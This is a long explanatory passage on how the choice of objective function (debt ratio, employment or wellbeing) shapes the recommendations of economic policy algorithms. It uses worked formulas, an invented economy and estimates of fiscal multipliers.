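# Choosing what a public decision algorithm optimises: debt reduction, full employment or wellbeing

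## What an objective function is, and how debt, employment and wellbeing are measured

A decision algorithm is a procedure, programmed by hand or learned from data, that chooses or recommends actions by scoring their predicted outcomes. The objective function is the formula that turns each predicted outcome into one number, and the algorithm picks the action with the best number. Central bank staff compute interest-rate paths in this way, researchers train software to set taxes in simulated economies, and public agencies use scoring systems to decide who gets a place on a programme. In each case, someone must first choose which outcomes score well.

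A government with high unemployment and unexpectedly high tax receipts could buy back some of its own bonds, pay councils and firms to take on workers, or open clinics for people with depression and anxiety. An algorithm that scores outcomes by public debt would probably recommend buying back bonds. If it scored the same forecasts by employment, it would recommend the hiring scheme, and if it scored them by how satisfied people are with their lives, it might well recommend the clinics. All three recommendations could come from the same data and forecasts, with no errors in the arithmetic.

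### The parts of a decision algorithm

Brayton, Laubach and Reifschneider (2014) published a full worked example in *Optimal-Control Monetary Policy in the FRB/US Model*. Writing for the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), they computed the path of interest rates that would have scored best from late 2012, when unemployment was about 8%, inflation was below the Fed's 2% goal, and the Fed's interest rate was already close to zero.

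An instrument is something the decision maker sets directly. Here it is the federal funds rate, the short-term interest rate that the Fed steers; for a finance ministry it would be tax rates, spending levels and benefit amounts. A model predicts what follows from each setting of the instrument. The Fed economists used FRB/US, the central bank's large model of the American economy, and started it from a forecast that matched the policymakers' own published projections. Targets are the outcomes that the objective rewards, in this case inflation near 2%, unemployment near its long-run normal level (written u*), and an interest rate that does not jump about. The objective function adds up the misses, quarter by quarter, and the algorithm looks for the interest-rate path with the smallest total:

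loss = sum over quarters t of 0.99^t × [ a × (inflation − 2)² + b × (unemployment − u*)² + c × (change in interest rate)² ]

The weights a, b and c set how much each target counts relative to the others. Suppose inflation is 1.5%, unemployment is 8% and, for illustration, u* is 5.5%. With equal weights, the inflation miss adds 0.25 to that quarter's loss and the unemployment miss adds 6.25. Because unemployment dominates the loss, the computed policy kept the interest rate near zero until early 2016, three quarters longer than the policymakers' projections implied. When the economists multiplied the weight on unemployment by ten, the first rise came another three quarters later.

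The factor 0.99^t discounts future misses. Each quarter of delay reduces how much a miss counts by 1%, so a miss ten years away counts about two-thirds as much as the same miss today. The time horizon is how far ahead the sum runs. Brayton and colleagues stopped at 20 years, by which time their model economy had more or less settled. Their calculation also had a constraint, which is a limit that no chosen action may break. The interest rate could not go below its effective lower bound, roughly zero. A constraint differs from a very large weight because it excludes any path that breaks the limit before scoring begins. With a weight, a big enough gain on another target could still outweigh the breach.

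An objective function with too short a horizon can badly misjudge a policy without anyone noticing. Policy that lowers unemployment may raise inflation only later, and if the objective function stops counting before then, the algorithm counts the jobs but not the price rises. Palash (1977), in *On the Specification of Unemployment and Inflation in the Objective Function*, ran into this problem in experiments with an earlier American model, when a standard forecast reached only eight to twelve quarters ahead. The best fix he found was to give no credit for unemployment below its estimated long-run rate. He called the rationale for this weak, since a long spell of very low unemployment might be exactly what people want, and he did not solve the horizon problem.

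### What will happen and what is wanted

An objective function states what somebody wants, while a model predicts what will happen. In *How econometric models help policy makers*, Don (2004) writes the model as y = f(x, z), where x is the government's instruments, z is everything outside its control and y is the outcomes. The objective is a separate function, W(y), and the task is to find the x that makes W as large as possible. Don, writing from the Dutch government's forecasting bureau, concludes that experts are responsible for f and the forecasts, and policymakers for W and the final choice of instruments.

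Better data improve f but do not change W. Kasy (2019) makes this the central argument of *No Data in the Void*. Evidence on past increases in the minimum wage can show what happened to employment, but it cannot show how much one person's job is worth relative to a higher wage for someone else. He adds that the list of policies under consideration is also a choice, and a policy left off the list cannot be selected, however well it would have scored.

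Palash's experiments show one reason why the separation is less clean in practice than in theory. With a squared penalty, each further point of inflation adds more to the loss than the last. Going from 2 points above target to 3 adds 5, and going from 8 to 9 adds 17. When the price shocks of 1973–74 drove inflation up, squared and exponential penalties gave it so much effective weight that the recommended policy became excessively deflationary, though nobody had changed their mind about how much inflation mattered. Palash could correct this only by looking at the state of the economy while setting the penalties, which the separation is supposed to rule out. Weights that seem reasonable in a calm year therefore need to be checked again when conditions worsen.

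### From fixed targets to squared misses

The split between model and objective goes back to Jan Tinbergen, the Dutch economist who built the first national macroeconomic model and became the first director of the Dutch planning bureau in 1945. *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies* (Tinbergen, 1952) describes a policy problem as an ordinary economic model with the knowns and unknowns swapped. An economist explaining the economy takes tax rates as given and solves for employment, while a policymaker takes the desired level of employment as given and solves for the tax rate.

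Tinbergen did not ask governments for a full objective function. Don recounts that he thought nobody would be able to write one down in practice, because it would have to weigh the interests of all citizens against each other, and that politicians would go straight to a set of fixed targets. Ragnar Frisch, the Norwegian economist who later shared the first Nobel prize in economics with him, was more hopeful and tried to find the function by interviewing politicians. Fixed targets turn policy into a set of equations, which lead to Tinbergen's rule that a government needs at least as many independent instruments as it has independent targets to hit. In one of his examples, Tinbergen used two instruments, government spending and the exchange rate, to meet targets for production and the balance of payments.

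Suppose a tax cut and a cash grant each create the same number of jobs for every euro they add to the deficit. A government with both tools still cannot raise employment without adding to the deficit, because any mixture of the two has the same effect as one of them alone. Acocella, Di Bartolomeo and Hughes Hallett (2011) give the general condition in *The theory of economic policy*: there must be enough instruments, and they must be independent, meaning that they can produce separate effects.

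Governments often have fewer instruments than targets, and then Tinbergen's equations usually have no solution. For example, a government might have 6% unemployment and a deficit of 2% of GDP, and want to cut unemployment to 4% without changing the deficit. Its only instrument is spending, and each extra 1% of GDP it spends lowers unemployment by one point and raises the deficit by one point. Cutting unemployment to 4% would take extra spending of 2% of GDP, but keeping the deficit at 2% allows no extra spending.

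Henri Theil, a younger Dutch economist, replaced the fixed targets with desired values and looked for the policy that came closest to them. He squared each miss, weighted it and added up the results. In the toy case, with x for extra spending, the loss is (2 − x)² + x². This is smallest at x = 1, where the government spends one unit and misses each target by a point. If unemployment counts three times as much, the loss is 3(2 − x)² + x² and the best x rises to 1.5. There is now always a best policy, which depends on the weights. An example from Theil in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* takes the same form. A planner minimises the squared changes in a country's savings ratio plus the squared gaps between actual and desired growth in consumption per head. A positive weight sets how much a change in the savings ratio counts relative to a gap in consumption growth.

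Squaring each deviation from a desired value is mathematically convenient, but it involves two value judgements. Large misses count disproportionately more than small ones, which many people would accept. Misses in either direction also count equally, so unemployment two points below its desired value is penalised as much as unemployment two points above. Don doubts that policymakers see it this way, since a setback gets them into deeper trouble than a windfall of the same size. Palash noted that economists usually defend the penalty on low unemployment because low unemployment may cause inflation, and that if the formula has a separate term for inflation, it counts the same harm twice.

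*Forecasting in Its Relation to Government Policy-Making* (Theil, 1960) also shows that the loss from acting on a wrong forecast grows with the square of the error, so an error twice as large does four times the harm. Theil used the Dutch planning bureau's forecasts for 1949 to 1955, which got the direction of change right far more often than not, but the predicted changes were on average only about 70% of the size of the actual ones. Most of the error came from wrong guesses about things outside the model, such as exports and import prices, which even a perfectly chosen objective would not have corrected.

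Tinbergen and Theil both treated the economy as a system that does not react to the policymaker's plans. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that households and firms anticipate policy and adjust, so equations estimated under one policy may fail under another. Acocella and colleagues accept the objection but argue that governments still have control, because private agents can rarely offset a policy completely and would seldom want to. Brayton and colleagues assumed that investors, employers and workers fully understand the interest-rate plan and believe it. Their calculation depends heavily on that belief, yet the plan lets inflation run a little above 2% later in the decade, and they point out that policymakers who optimised again in 2016 would not want to carry it out.

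### Where the objective sits in different systems

Optimisers that compute fiscal or monetary paths, like the Fed's, have an objective written as a formula, so anyone can read the weights and dispute them. Their output is advice, and at the Fed, staff report these paths alongside the results of simpler rules to the committee that sets interest rates, which uses its own judgement.

Learning systems trained in simulated economies find a policy by trial and error. They use reinforcement learning, in which software adjusts its behaviour to collect as much numerical reward as it can. The reward serves as the objective function, and a simulated economy of artificial workers and firms serves as the model. The software tries a tax schedule, the simulated workers respond, the reward rises or falls, and the cycle repeats many thousands of times. Because the designers write the reward but not the policy,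 they may notice a mistake in the reward only when they see the behaviour it has produced.

Administrative systems decide individual cases, such as who gets a benefit or a place on a training course. Their designers often train them to predict something accurately, which hides the objective in the choice of what to predict. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) describes a school that can pay to help some of its students pass a leaving exam. The school trains a model on earlier programmes to predict which students the aid will work for, and admits students accordingly. More accurate predictions mean more passes, but they don't account for which students get the help or how much a pass is worth to each of them. Some of the selected students may not turn up, and others may learn to look like good candidates. Rosenfeld and Xu show that accuracy amounts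 to a social welfare function, a formula that combines many people's wellbeing into one ranking of outcomes. In this odd version, a person's wellbeing is whether the system predicted their case correctly, and everyone counts equally.

The school's goal is presumably young people with better prospects. Correct predictions are a proxy for it, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for a goal nobody can measure fully. Kasy gives an example from employment agencies. If software maximises the share of proposed matches that end in a job, and the system penalises people who turn a match down, the software might steer workers into lower-paid jobs for which they are overqualified. The proxy would improve while the workers' lives got worse, a danger usually called Goodhart's law. The debt ratio, the unemployment rate and average life satisfaction are also proxies. They stand in for a state that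 can cover its costs, decent work for those who want it, and lives that go well.

### The debt ratio

The debt ratio is government debt as a percentage of a year's national output (GDP). Eurostat's *Government debt at 88.9% of GDP in euro area* (2026), a quarterly release from the EU's statistical office, defines debt as the deposits, bonds and loans that all levels of government owe, at face value, excluding what they owe each other. The total is divided by the GDP of the last four quarters. The figure is gross, meaning that what the government owns is not subtracted. In early 2026 the ratio ranged from 25.2% in Estonia to 143.5% in Greece.

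Since it is a ratio, it can fall while debt rises. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 Spain's government debt grew from €1,667 billion to €1,740 billion, yet its ratio went down from 103.3% to 101.6%, because GDP grew faster than the debt. The equation that Fatas (2025), in *The macroeconomic drivers of fiscal sustainability*, gives as the standard one separates the forces at work:

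next ratio = ratio × (1 + interest) / (1 + growth) − primary balance

Interest is the average rate the government pays on its debt. The primary balance is revenue minus all spending except interest, as a percentage of GDP, so a surplus is positive. Growth is the growth of GDP in current prices (Malta Fiscal Advisory Council, *Snow ball effects and stock flow adjustments*, 2024), so it includes inflation.

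If a country has debt of 100% of GDP, an interest rate of 3%, growth of 4% and a primary deficit of 1% of GDP, the first term is 100 × 1.03 / 1.04, or 99.04. Subtracting a primary balance of −1 gives a new debt ratio of 100.04. The government borrowed to cover both its primary deficit and its interest payments, but the ratio hardly moved. With growth of 2%, the same budget would have raised it to almost 102.

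Malta's fiscal council writes this formula so that a positive primary balance adds to debt, whereas in Fatas a positive balance reduces it. The sign is therefore worth checking before the formula is used in an algorithm. If a programmer put the Maltese figure into the Fatas formula, an algorithm minimising debt would count every extra euro of borrowing as a euro of debt repaid, and would recommend as much borrowing as the constraints allowed.

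The formula also doesn't account for every change in debt. Debt can grow by more than the deficit when a government borrows to lend the money on, or when it has debt in a foreign currency that rises in value. Economists call the difference the stock-flow adjustment. CORE Econ's *Public debt*, a textbook unit, includes it alongside deficits, interest, inflation and growth in explaining the pandemic year, when the average debt ratio in advanced economies jumped from about 100% to more than 120%. A model that omits the adjustment will sometimes miss a good part of the change in debt.

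### Unemployment and full employment

Most statistical offices follow the definition of unemployment from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency. A person is unemployed if they did less than an hour of paid work in the survey week, looked for work in the past four weeks, and could start within about two weeks. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people as a percentage of the labour force, which is the employed plus the unemployed.

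The unemployment count therefore excludes people who want a job but have stopped looking, and people who could not start soon because they are ill or caring for someone. Part-time workers who want full-time hours count as employed. People who stop looking also leave the labour force, so the unemployment rate can fall without anyone finding work. If 60 people in a labour force of 1,000 are unemployed, the rate is 6%. If ten of them stop looking, the rate falls to 50 out of 990, or just over 5%.

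Full employment is harder to measure because it does not mean zero unemployment. Some people are always between jobs, and if employers compete for too few workers, wages and prices may rise faster. The Federal Reserve's *Statement on Longer Run Goals* (2026) describes maximum employment as the highest level that the economy can sustain with stable prices. It sets a goal of 2% for inflation but sets no number for employment, on the grounds that the maximum is "not directly measurable" and changes over time for reasons largely unrelated to monetary policy. Economists instead estimate it, commonly by finding the unemployment rate at which inflation has tended to hold steady, and revise their estimates as new data come in.

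An objective function of the kind that Brayton and colleagues used still needs a single value for u*, the natural rate of unemployment. In their calculation for late 2014, it was 5.35%. Five years later, American unemployment had fallen to 3.5% while inflation stayed below 2%. A 2019 Federal Reserve staff memo described the natural rate as declining and uncertain, and noted that such changes were hard to follow as they happened. An algorithm that still used the 2014 value would have penalised 3.5% unemployment as heavily as 7.2%, and favoured policies that raised it. Setting u* too low can also do harm. Acocella and colleagues cite work that attributes the failure of American policy against inflation in the 1970s partly to the Fed's misjudging, from the data it had at the time, how much the economy could produce. Of the numbers in the formula, u* is perhaps the one that most needs to be given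 as a range instead of a single value.

### Life satisfaction, indices and dashboards

The most common single measure of wellbeing is people's own rating of their lives. In Britain, statisticians ask people, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" and average their answers on a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). In its international poll, Gallup asks people to place themselves on a ladder, where the top step represents the best life they can imagine and the bottom step the worst. The two questions are similar, but their averages are not interchangeable.

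Life satisfaction suits an optimiser because it is a single number, and respondents decide for themselves how much health counts against income, so the statistical office does not have to. But averaging the answers assumes that a move from 3 to 4 equals a move from 8 to 9, and that one person's 7 equals another's. Both assumptions are hard to verify. Answers also shift with the questions asked just before and with whether an interviewer is present.

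A composite index is another way to produce a single number. The UN's Human Development Index combines life expectancy, schooling and national income per head, which its designers chose to weight equally. An algorithm can maximise such an index, but this means accepting the designers' weights. A dashboard shows the indicators side by side without combining them. Britain's statistical office presents national wellbeing this way, and the United Nations has favoured the same form in its work on measures to be used alongside GDP. A minister can use a dashboard to form a judgement, but if one policy does better on health and another on housing, an algorithm cannot rank them until someone supplies weights or constraints.

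### How often the numbers arrive, and how far to trust them

| Measure | How often | Delay | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio, euro area | Quarterly | Almost four months | Revisions to GDP |
| Unemployment rate, US | Monthly | About three weeks after the survey week | Sampling; a monthly change under about 0.2 points may be noise |
| Full employment | Estimated, never observed | Revised for years afterwards | Choice of model, later data |
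| Life satisfaction | Quarterly or yearly | Several months, often longer | Sampling, question wording and order |

The debt ratio seems the most solid of these measures because it comes from accounts and not from a sample of households, but estimates of its divisor, GDP, are revised. In July 2026 Eurostat put the euro area's ratio at the end of the first quarter at 88.9%. By 21 October, when Eurostat published its next release, *Government debt at 88.8% of GDP in euro area* (2026), and Euronews published *Eurozone debt climbs to 88.8% of GDP* (2026), the first-quarter figure had been revised to 88.4%. The debt figure, about €14.2 trillion, had barely changed, which implies that statisticians had raised their estimate of GDP by roughly half a per cent. An algorithm that compared July's stored 88.9% with October's 88.8% for the second quarter would have recorded a small fall, although the ratio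 rose by 0.4 points on the revised figures.

Life satisfaction figures are not revised much, but the effect of a policy on the national average is usually too small for a survey to detect. Answers on the 0 to 10 scale typically have a standard deviation of about two points, so a survey of 1,000 people, the usual size for one country in Gallup's poll, gives an average with a margin of error of about 0.12 either way. If a mental health programme reached 2% of the population and raised their satisfaction by an average of half a point, which would be a good result, the national average would rise by only 0.01. Reducing the margin of error to that size would take a sample of about 150,000. An algorithm that judged the programme by next year's national average would therefore be reacting almost entirely to chance. Its designers would do better to compare participants with similar people who did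 not take part, and put the estimated effect into the model.

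## What the algorithm does when given one target alone

An invented economy shows how much a budget can depend on which of the three goals the algorithm is given. The government owes 90% of GDP, unemployment is 7%, inflation is 2%, and economists put full employment at an unemployment rate of 4%. The algorithm's only instrument is public spending, which it can change for one year by x% of GDP, where x ranges from −4 (a cut) to +4 (an increase). If it leaves spending alone, the figures stay the same. A real finance ministry would have more instruments, and their effects would be slower and messier.

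### From spending to debt, jobs and prices

The fiscal multiplier, m, is the change in national output that follows a one-unit change in public spending. Here it is 0.6, so extra spending of 1% of GDP raises output by 0.6%, and a cut of the same size lowers it by 0.6%. Unemployment falls by half a point for every 1% of extra output. Multiplying the two gives 0.3 points for each 1% of GDP spent:

unemployment = 7 − 0.3x

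The debt ratio takes a little longer, because spending moves both halves of the fraction. The government borrows x to pay for the spending. Output grows by 0.6x, and 0.4 of that growth comes back in taxes, which is 0.24x, so debt rises by 0.76x. Meanwhile the larger GDP shrinks the old debt, as a share of output, by 0.9 × 0.6x, or 0.54x. Subtracting 0.54x from 0.76x leaves 0.22x:

debt ratio ≈ 90 + 0.22x

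This shortcut is accurate enough for small changes. At x = +4 it gives 90.88, and the full calculation gives 93.04 / 1.024 = 90.86.

Inflation stays at 2% if the government cuts spending. If it spends more, employers and suppliers run short of capacity, and inflation goes up with the square of the increase:

inflation = 2 + 0.1x² (when x is positive)

The first 1% of GDP adds 0.1 points to inflation and the fourth adds 0.7.

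### Three budgets from one forecast

With the debt ratio as its only target, the algorithm cuts spending by the full 4%. Debt falls to 89.1% of GDP and unemployment rises to 8.2%. With employment as its only target, it raises spending by the full 4%. Unemployment falls to 5.8%, still well short of full employment, which would take a spending increase of 10% of GDP.

People dislike both unemployment and inflation, and the wellbeing score counts a point of unemployment as 1.66 points of inflation, a ratio that comes from life satisfaction surveys. The algorithm therefore minimises 1.66 × (7 − 0.3x) + 2 + 0.1x². Each extra 1% of GDP lowers the unemployment part by 0.498, while the inflation part rises at a rate of 0.2x. The total is lowest where these two rates are equal, at x = 0.498 / 0.2, or about 2.5.

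| Only target | Change in spending, % of GDP | Debt ratio | Unemployment | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −4 | 89.1 | 8.2 | 2.0 |
| Employment | +4 | 90.9 | 5.8 | 3.6 |
| Wellbeing score | +2.5 | 90.5 | 6.3 | 2.6 |

When the target is debt or employment, the algorithm goes to the edge of the permitted range, because every further step improves the score by the same amount. Whoever set the limit at 4% therefore also set the size of the cut under the debt objective, and a 6% limit would have produced a 6% cut. The algorithm stops earlier under the wellbeing objective only because that score includes inflation, which worsens faster with each step.

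The debt objective also achieves very little. It lowers the debt ratio by 0.9 points but raises unemployment by 1.2 points, which is 120,000 people in a labour force of 10 million. Because the objective contains only debt, the algorithm gives those jobs no weight, and would accept the same rise in unemployment for a tenth of the debt reduction.

### When a different multiplier reverses the answer

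So far, spending has raised the debt ratio. That depends on the multiplier. For any value of m, the first-year change in the ratio is

x − 0.4mx − 0.9mx = (1 − 1.3m)x

The first term is the borrowing, the second is the extra tax revenue, and the third is the effect of a larger GDP on the old debt. Spending raises the debt ratio only if m is below 1/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 0.77. Above that value, cutting spending raises the ratio.

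The general formula appears in the European Commission's *Debt reduction and fiscal multipliers* (2012), published during the euro crisis. The critical multiplier is 1 divided by the sum of the debt ratio and the share of extra output that returns to the budget, so it falls as the debt ratio rises. If 40% of extra output comes back in taxes, the critical multiplier is 1.53 at Estonia's debt ratio of 25.2% and 0.54 at Greece's 143.5%. The Commission judged at the time that more than a third of euro area countries would probably have higher debt ratios in the first year of a consolidation (spending cuts or tax rises to shrink the deficit) than if they did nothing.

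If m is 0.9 in the invented economy, the debt formula becomes 90 − 0.17x. An algorithm that minimises the debt ratio after one year now raises spending by 4% of GDP, which lowers the ratio to 89.3%. An algorithm given the employment objective takes the same action, so changing one estimated number removes the conflict between the two goals.

The conflict returns over a longer horizon. Suppose output returns to its old path in the second year, and growth just offsets the interest on any extra debt. The temporary boost to GDP has gone, but the borrowing remains. The government spent an extra 4% of GDP and recovered 0.4 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.44% of GDP in taxes, so the debt ratio settles at 92.6%. If it had cut spending by 4% of GDP instead, the ratio would have risen to 90.7% in the first year and then settled at 87.4%. An algorithm that minimises the debt ratio in the first year therefore spends as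 much as it can, while one that minimises it in the third year cuts as much as it can, even though the target and multiplier are the same. A permanent cut would keep saving money, so the case for cutting would get stronger with each year added to the horizon.

The Commission's simulations follow the same pattern. With a first-year multiplier of 1.5, which is at the high end, and effects on output that fade slowly, a country with debt of 100% of GDP needs three years of consolidation before its debt is lower than it would otherwise have been. The simulations also include a case in which investors look only at this year's debt ratio and demand higher interest when it rises after a cut. That can prolong the rise in debt, but the rise lasts into the medium term only if debt is high and multipliers are large and persistent.

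A more practical danger is an algorithm that runs again every year with the wrong multiplier. If m is set to 0.6 but is actually 0.9, a one-year debt minimiser cuts spending by 4% and predicts a ratio of 89.1%, but the result is 90.7%. Unless someone corrects the multiplier, the next calculation will again favour the largest cut allowed. Eyraud and Weber (2013), in *The Challenge of Debt Reduction during Fiscal Consolidation*, warned of governments doing the same without an algorithm, repeatedly tightening to force the ratio towards an official target.

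### What the estimates say

Measuring the multiplier is hard because governments often spend more when the economy is weak, so a simple comparison would make spending look harmful. *AI Meets Fiscal Policy* (Das, Furceri and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4.1 to read decades of quarterly country reports and pick out spending changes whose stated motive was unrelated to current economic conditions, such as a long-term plan to shrink the state. On reports that experts had already coded, its answers matched theirs more than 93% of the time. Across 64 countries, the median multiplier was 0.74 after one year and 0.67 after two.

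The median multiplier of 0.74 is almost exactly at the invented economy's threshold. At that value, raising spending by 4% of GDP would lift the first-year debt ratio by about 0.15 points, less than a third of Eurostat's revision to the euro area's ratio between July and October 2026. But the multipliers for the middle half of the countries ranged from about 0 to 1.5, and over that range the same spending could raise the ratio by as much as 4 points or lower it by as much as 3.8.

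A government can narrow the range somewhat by considering its own circumstances. Das and colleagues found larger multipliers in downturns, under fixed exchange rates and in economies that trade less. Salmon (2025), in *The Government Spending Multiplier*, surveyed studies whose estimates run from −3 to 3 and concluded that most credible ones fall between 0.5 and 0.9, higher when the economy has spare capacity and lower when public debt is high. Renzi (2025), in *New evidence on state-dependent fiscal multipliers*, put the multiplier near zero in expansions. The invented country has spare capacity, which suggests a higher multiplier, and high debt, which suggests a lower one, so 0.77 remains plausible. Before anyone acts on the output of a short-horizon debt minimiser, its designers should run it across the whole plausible range to see whether the recommendation switches from cutting to spending,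 which would mean that the budget depends on the multiplier they chose.

### When consolidation has lowered debt ratios

The results of actual consolidations are about as mixed as expected from the multipliers. In a chapter for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Ando, Asonuma and colleagues (2023) studied 21 advanced and 33 emerging economies over several decades. The average consolidation had no statistically significant effect on the debt ratio. When a country improved its primary balance, the ratio fell only 52% of the time.

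Successful consolidations were typically worth about 0.4% of GDP and lowered the debt ratio by 0.7 percentage points in the first year and 2.1 points after five years. Ando and colleagues defined success by whether the ratio fell, so it would be a mistake for a model to use these figures as the expected effect of a cut. The conditions that went with success are more useful. The chance of success rose from about 50% to 75% when both the country and the world economy were growing strongly and financial markets were calm. In advanced economies, successful programmes also relied more on spending cuts and less on tax rises than unsuccessful ones.

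Lower GDP was only part of the reason for failure. Governments also took on debt outside the ordinary budget, for example when they rescued state-owned companies or paid overdue bills. The invented model leaves out these stock-flow adjustments.

*Fiscal Consolidation and Public Debt* (Ando, Mishra and colleagues, 2024) describes two countries that ran primary surpluses with opposite results. Germany ran steady surpluses in a growing economy and lowered its debt-to-GDP ratio from 69% in 2016 to 59% in 2019. Italy's primary surplus averaged 2.8% of potential GDP between 2011 and 2014, yet its debt ratio rose from 120% to 135%, largely because growth was so weak.

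Frangiamore, Furceri and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Fiscal Consolidations on the Debt Distribution*, found a more encouraging result in data from 192 countries. They identified unexpected spending cuts by comparing actual government spending with the IMF's forecast from October of the same year. A cut of 1% of GDP lowered the debt ratio by about 0.7 points immediately and 0.9 points after two years. The results probably differ partly because Frangiamore and colleagues looked only at spending, while Ando and colleagues included tax rises. Hong, Mohiuddin and colleagues (2026), in *HANK-Based Fiscal Consolidation for a High-Debt Advanced Euro Area Economy*, also found in a simulated economy that spending cuts reduce debt faster than tax rises, with less harm to growth. Even so, an immediate fall of 0.7 points would require a multiplier of only about 0.2 in the invented economy, far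 below most estimates.

The findings on timing probably matter most for designing an algorithm. An algorithm that minimises debt and assumes one fixed multiplier cuts spending in slumps and booms alike. The invented country's unemployment rate is three points above its full-employment level, which is roughly the situation where cuts have been least likely to work.

### Debt as a means

None of this settles whether a government should want a lower debt ratio. Some things are worth having for their own sake, and others only for what they lead to. An algorithm whose objective function targets something of the second kind will keep pursuing it even after it stops bringing those benefits.

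The economist Abba Lerner argued in 1943 that public debt is purely a means. He opened his essay by calling the elimination of economic insecurity the most important task facing society, apart from winning the war (Bell 1999, *Functional Finance*). Under his doctrine, functional finance, governments judge each budget by its effects on the economy. If people and firms spend too little to keep everyone employed, the government should cut taxes or spend more. If they spend so much that prices rise, it should do the reverse. Whether the budget balances does not matter in itself, and the government can print money if it needs to. In an objective function, this means giving debt a weight of zero. The wellbeing score above already does this, so a rise in debt to 90.5% does not lower it.

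Lerner allowed an exception for debt that a country owes abroad or in a foreign currency, because its government cannot print the money to repay it. Woytinsky, in *Lerner's Economics of Employment*, a review of Lerner's later book, agreed that a balanced budget should not be treated as an end in itself but thought Lerner's arguments for financing the state with printed money were very weak. Functional finance is also politically difficult because it needs a government that will raise taxes promptly when inflation appears, which voters seldom welcome.

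Onaran makes a modern version of the case in *Changing the focus*. She argues that debt and deficits are outcomes of policy, and that its aim should be people's wellbeing, through decent jobs, equality and sustainability. If governments take care of these, she adds, "the budget takes care of itself". In the invented economy, that is false at a multiplier of 0.6 and true for only a year at 0.9. Her argument depends on public spending on health, education and childcare making the economy more productive for decades, an effect the model leaves out. She may well be right where that effect is large enough, but it has to be estimated case by case.

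### The case for a debt target

Interest is the most visible cost of debt. AsiaOne's *IMF dials up calls for urgent fiscal consolidation* (2026) reports that the IMF projects governments' average borrowing cost will rise from 2.3% in 2021 to 3.7% by 2031. American interest payments are projected to rise from 2.8% of GDP before the pandemic to 5.3%, about as much as projected spending on Social Security, the country's public pension system. In several countries, the interest rate now exceeds expected growth. With debt of 90% of GDP, interest of 5% and growth of 3%, a government needs a primary surplus of 1.7% of GDP just to keep its debt ratio stable.

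Interest savings alone would hardly justify the cut that the debt objective recommends. With a multiplier of 0.6, a one-year cut of 4% of GDP leaves debt about 3 points of GDP lower once output has recovered. At an interest rate of 3.7%, that saves roughly 0.11% of GDP a year, but the cut lowers output by 2.4% of GDP in the year it is made.

The risk of a crisis is a stronger reason to reduce debt, but it is harder to put into a formula. *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, models a borrowing rate that rises with debt, so that interest costs grow faster than the debt does. Hedge funds that buy government bonds with borrowed money add to the risk, because a shock can force them to sell quickly. A debt level that looked safe one year can then become dangerous the next, even if the budget doesn't change.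 Xinhua's *IMF official highlights mounting global fiscal challenges* (2026) cites IMF research that found that market interest rates react more to fiscal news when debt is high. The IMF (2026) concludes that countries at higher risk should act before markets force a more painful adjustment.

The BIS finds it difficult to identify any single threshold beyond which debt becomes unsafe, and lists other warning signs, including short maturities, large refinancing needs and debt in foreign currency. The gap between the interest rate and the growth rate is a poor predictor of crises, since many began when it was low or negative. An algorithm that minimises the debt ratio does not account for any of this, and treats a percentage point of long-dated debt in the country's own currency the same as a percentage point of dollar loans due next month.

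Low debt also leaves a government room to borrow in a recession, a war or a pandemic. To have that room, it must rebuild its finances in good years, and many governments don't. The BIS finds that primary surpluses rose as debt rose in the 1980s and 1990s, but that this response had vanished by 2024. A debt target can commit a government to rebuilding its finances in good years. This supports cutting in booms, when Ando and colleagues found that cuts were most likely to work, but it doesn't support cutting at 7% unemployment.

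The last argument is about fairness. Salmon cites James Buchanan's 1958 view that deficit spending is a form of deferred taxation, so people too young to vote, or not yet born, will pay for benefits that others have already enjoyed. The strength of this argument depends on what the money bought. It is reasonable to ask later taxpayers to help pay for a railway or school system they use, but much less reasonable to ask them to help pay for a tax cut their grandparents spent. The debt ratio does not distinguish between the two. Onaran points out that national accounts don't distinguish between them well either, because they record teachers' and nurses' wages as day-to-day spending rather than investment.

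All four arguments value low debt for what it brings or prevents, so Lerner seems right that debt is a means. But an objective may still need a debt term, depending on what the model leaves out. If the model ran for fifty years and forecast crises, interest and future taxes reliably, the harm from debt would show up in employment and wellbeing, and a separate penalty would count it twice. No existing model does this well. In a model that stops after a year or two, such as the invented one, a debt term or a debt limit is a crude stand-in for debt's later effects.

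### Is work worth having for its own sake?

People want jobs partly for the income, and income can come from elsewhere. If the government paid every unemployed person their old wage for as long as they were out of work, and this removed everything bad about unemployment, then employment would matter only as a means to income. An algorithm should then be free to choose benefits over jobs whenever benefits were cheaper.

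Many people would say that no benefit fully replaces work, because a job can also give a person standing among others, a reason to get up, and the knowledge that somebody needs what they do. On that view, an objective that scores only household income will undervalue a hiring scheme. An objective that scores only the unemployment rate gives no credit for higher benefits, however much they help the people who receive them, because they do not reduce unemployment and may even raise it.

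Status and purpose also depend on the job. An algorithm that targets the unemployment rate could score well by giving people an hour a week of pointless paid work, which is enough to stop them counting as unemployed. Onaran asks for decent pay, security and conditions, and lists free time for voluntary activities among the things a government should measure. People also find purpose in raising children, studying or caring for a parent. The sensible goal is probably good work for those who want it. That makes work partly an end in itself, though the unemployment rate captures only a small part of its value.

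### Wellbeing, or the freedom to pursue it

Of the three targets, wellbeing has the best claim to be an end in itself. Any explanation of why debt or jobs matter eventually comes to their effect on people's lives, and it would be odd to ask why that matters. *Wellbeing, choice and sustainability*, from the British think tank IPPR, makes a more practical case for aiming policy directly at wellbeing and choice. It argues that GDP growth no longer leads dependably to higher income, nor higher income to greater wellbeing and opportunity. Growth would then be only one possible contributor.

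A long-standing objection to maximising wellbeing is that governments should secure people's freedoms, not manage their feelings. One reason is that feelings adapt. Someone who has lived for years with poor housing and few prospects may have stopped expecting anything better and report being fairly satisfied, so an algorithm that maximises reported satisfaction would do little for them. The economist Amartya Sen argued for this reason that governments should look at what people are able to do and be. Another reason is concern about state power. If compulsory therapy raised average life satisfaction more than voluntary therapy did, a wellbeing objective would favour compulsion. Many people would think the state had no right to make that choice, even if the forecast were correct.

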